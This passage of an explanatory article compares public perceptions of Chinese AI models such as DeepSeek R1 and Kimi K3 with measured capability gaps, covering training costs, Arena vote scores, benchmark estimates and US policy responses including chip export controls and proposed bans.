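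OpenAI had also announced o3 in December 2024, with much better scores than o1. The public couldn't use o3 until April 2025, so people choosing a chatbot could reasonably leave it out, but anyone asking which country had the most capable AI needed to include it.

Most people who tried the app were comparing DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was free to everyone, with the free version of ChatGPT. Free ChatGPT users mostly got GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model. Suppose a student gave both free apps the same difficult maths problem and only DeepSeek solved it. She would be right to switch to DeepSeek for her homework. But the result wouldn't show that DeepSeek had overtaken OpenAI, because she would have tested DeepSeek's best model but not OpenAI's.

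### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The famous training cost was for V3, which DeepSeek had released in December and then used as the starting point for R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to about $5.6 million. The report stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries.

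Many people compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, staff and research. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of one training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that week that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. V3 also came out later, when the same capability had become cheaper to produce. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But one training run is still the fairer comparison even if his figure is wrong.

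The public was closer to the truth about the price of using R1. A newsletter from January 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that R1 rivalled o1 at a cost 30 times lower. A low price doesn't prove a low training cost, because companies choose their own profit margins, but a programmer who paid for every answer would save money whatever the training cost.

DeepSeek has not consistently kept its price advantage over smaller American models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In its next comparison, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

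DeepSeek's cost figure was public a month before the market fell, so the app's popularity may have made investors notice it. But R1 had also come out only a week before the fall, and *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (Aspan, 2025) described the drop in technology shares as part of a wider sell-off. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the $593 billion loss was due to the app's position in the download chart.

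Cheaper AI also wasn't obviously bad for Nvidia. If a company can do the same work with a tenth of the chips, it might buy fewer chips, or it might find so many new uses for AI that it buys more. Investors could have been right about DeepSeek's costs and still wrong about the effect on chip sales.

### How votes shrink the gap

The answer to the third claim, that the United States had lost its lead, varied widely depending on the measure. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual report, reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in Arena scores had fallen from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

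A percentage lead in Arena scores doesn't mean much, because only the difference in points matters. With scores near 1,370, the American model's 1.70% lead was about 23 points, so it should have won about 53% of votes between the two models.

Two models separated by a lead of that size can still differ greatly in ability. CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Arena's scale is almost the same, but it measures the odds of winning a vote. In CAISI's 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high.

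Suppose this ratio holds for every kind of question, the two models' mistakes are independent, and voters always recognise the correct reply when there is only one. When both replies are right or both are wrong, voters split evenly.

| Question | DeepSeek V4 Pro is right | GPT-5.5 is right | GPT-5.5's share of votes | GPT-5.5's lead on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 50% | 93% | 71% | 158 points |
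| Everyday question | 98% | 99.8% | 51% | 6 points |

On everyday questions, a 460-point gap in ability produces a 6-point gap in votes, even if voters notice every mistake. Real voters miss many mistakes, which usually shrinks the gap further.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz used Arena scores to compare open and closed models, and wrote that the two "raced side-by-side for nearly a year" after R1. The UK AI Security Institute tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks over most of 2025, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models were then 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. Both descriptions can be accurate, because few people on Arena ask models to carry out cyberattacks.

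### Three months or eight?

Systematic tests disagree with each other too. Most of the estimates below compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open models are usually Chinese and the best closed ones American, so people use this comparison as a proxy for the gap between the two countries.

| Estimate | What it measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, R1 at its release, January 2025 | Broad index | 130 days |
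| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects, including cyber and software | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Broad index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Broad index | 93 days |

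Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The maths benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks were close to saturated; on PhD-level science, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro 90%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

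*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Leaked questions are one possible explanation. Another is that companies, without cheating, improve most at what they can measure, and they can't run the private tests on their own models.

CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce and its role includes advancing American leadership in AI. When it published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. It is fair to say that DeepSeek was trailing,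 but "far behind" is harder to justify for the other subjects.

The 2026 estimate is still worth taking seriously, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores, and reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American equivalent. But the eight-month gap depends on giving the five subjects equal weight, and it is much smaller for someone who only needs help with science or maths.

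Timing also affects Raschka's figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. His measure also leaves out closed Chinese models, so the gap between the countries could be smaller than 93 days. It could also be larger, because American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Nor are all open models Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

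The cyber gap is about twice the overall gap in the late-2026 estimates, but a model six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, the open model it ranked highest for cyber, could turn Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A government worried about attacks needs to know what a model can do as well as how many months it trails the leader.

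### Bans, bills and chips

The clearest early effect of DeepSeek's perceived ability was on what politicians talked about. Trump responded to the release by calling it a "wake-up call", and in April 2025 a House science subcommittee held a hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Such a hearing would have been much less likely without the public reaction. It is harder to show that the model's perceived ability changed any particular law.

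Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on 31 January, four days after the market fell. Governor Greg Abbott said he was concerned that Chinese apps were harvesting data. The same order covered the social network RedNote and several share-trading apps, so the quality of DeepSeek's answers can't have been the main reason. The app's popularity probably mattered, since officials have little reason to ban an app that nobody has installed. But a popular app with a mediocre model would have raised the same concern about data.

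Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025 on similar grounds, warning that the Chinese government could get hold of users' data. Here too, the timing suggests that DeepSeek's fame helped prompt the bill, though the stated motive was unrelated to capability.

The model's apparent capability played a bigger part in arguments about chip exports. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley cited DeepSeek in early February when they urged Lutnick to tighten the controls.

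But people could also use R1's reputation to argue against the controls. If DeepSeek had built an excellent model with weaker chips, perhaps the controls didn't work. Supporters of the controls could reply that DeepSeek had bought the H800s before the government closed the loophole, and would have done even better with more chips. People could therefore agree that R1 was a great model and still disagree about the controls.

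In April 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20, a later chip that Nvidia had designed for China, as the senators had wanted. The timing alone does not show that DeepSeek caused the restriction. The government told Nvidia it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and in July it agreed to allow sales again.

Foreign policy could also matter more to officials than how capable they thought R1 was. TechRadar reports that the US nearly put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China. An official could have supported or opposed the blacklist whether they thought R1 was far behind American models or equal to them.

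### What the public got right

Specialists had noticed DeepSeek before its app climbed the download charts. When V3 came out in December 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it a "frontier-grade" model trained on "a joke of a budget". Few people outside the field paid attention until R1. One interpretation is that the public reaction exaggerated the details but forced politicians to face a change already under way.

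There is good evidence that the change was real. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around the release of R1. A gap of 130 days was small enough to matter to any company choosing a model, especially at a thirtieth of the price. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Developers who downloaded the models months after the panic presumably had better reasons for doing so than the news coverage.

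Policymakers had spent more than two years restricting China's access to chips, so the claim that they had neglected China is weaker. They had paid less attention to the possibility that American businesses would build on Chinese models because the models were free to download and good enough. The public reaction drew attention to this possibility, even though people often reacted for the wrong reasons, such as the $5.6 million figure.

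Later in 2025 the government started measuring the gap. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation that September, citing the plan as the reason. The plan plausibly included this requirement because of R1, but this is an inference.

### Kimi K3 and the ban that didn't happen

The link between a model's reputation and policy is much better documented for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Within three days demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk from 6–8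 months to "a matter of weeks". Shen also noted that K3 had beaten the top American models on Arena's leaderboard for building websites.

The excitement about K3 had solid support, unlike the belief that R1 had cost almost nothing. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work. On that test, K3 met 51% of the graders' criteria and Fable 5 met 56%. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release, well under six months but much more than a few weeks.

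Despite its reputation for being cheap, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on the office test and took nearly an hour per task. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) described K3's price as dramatically lower than those of comparable models. A model with a lower price per word can still cost more per job if it writes many more words.

Officials in Washington reacted within days. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3's rise was "reigniting" attempts to effectively ban foreign open models. The Commerce Department had already considered blacklisting several Chinese AI companies in 2025. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, said the options now included sanctions and stopping American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers.

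Officials had other motives too. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation, and suggested that the company had got around the limits on chip exports. These accusations could justify sanctions even if K3 were a poor model, but its strength made them more urgent, since a weak copy would cause little concern.

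On 23 July, during this debate, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest leading models at cyberattacks. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Officials who had seen K3 ranked near the top of a general index, or first at building websites, could easily have expected a much smaller gap.

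The administration didn't impose the ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the administration's AI framework left out open models. K3's reputation had helped to put a ban on the agenda, but The Decoder attributes the change of course to an outcry from Silicon Valley, where many companies had come to rely on cheap Chinese models. The cyber results may also have reassured some officials, but their only documented connection to the decision is that they came out at about the same time.
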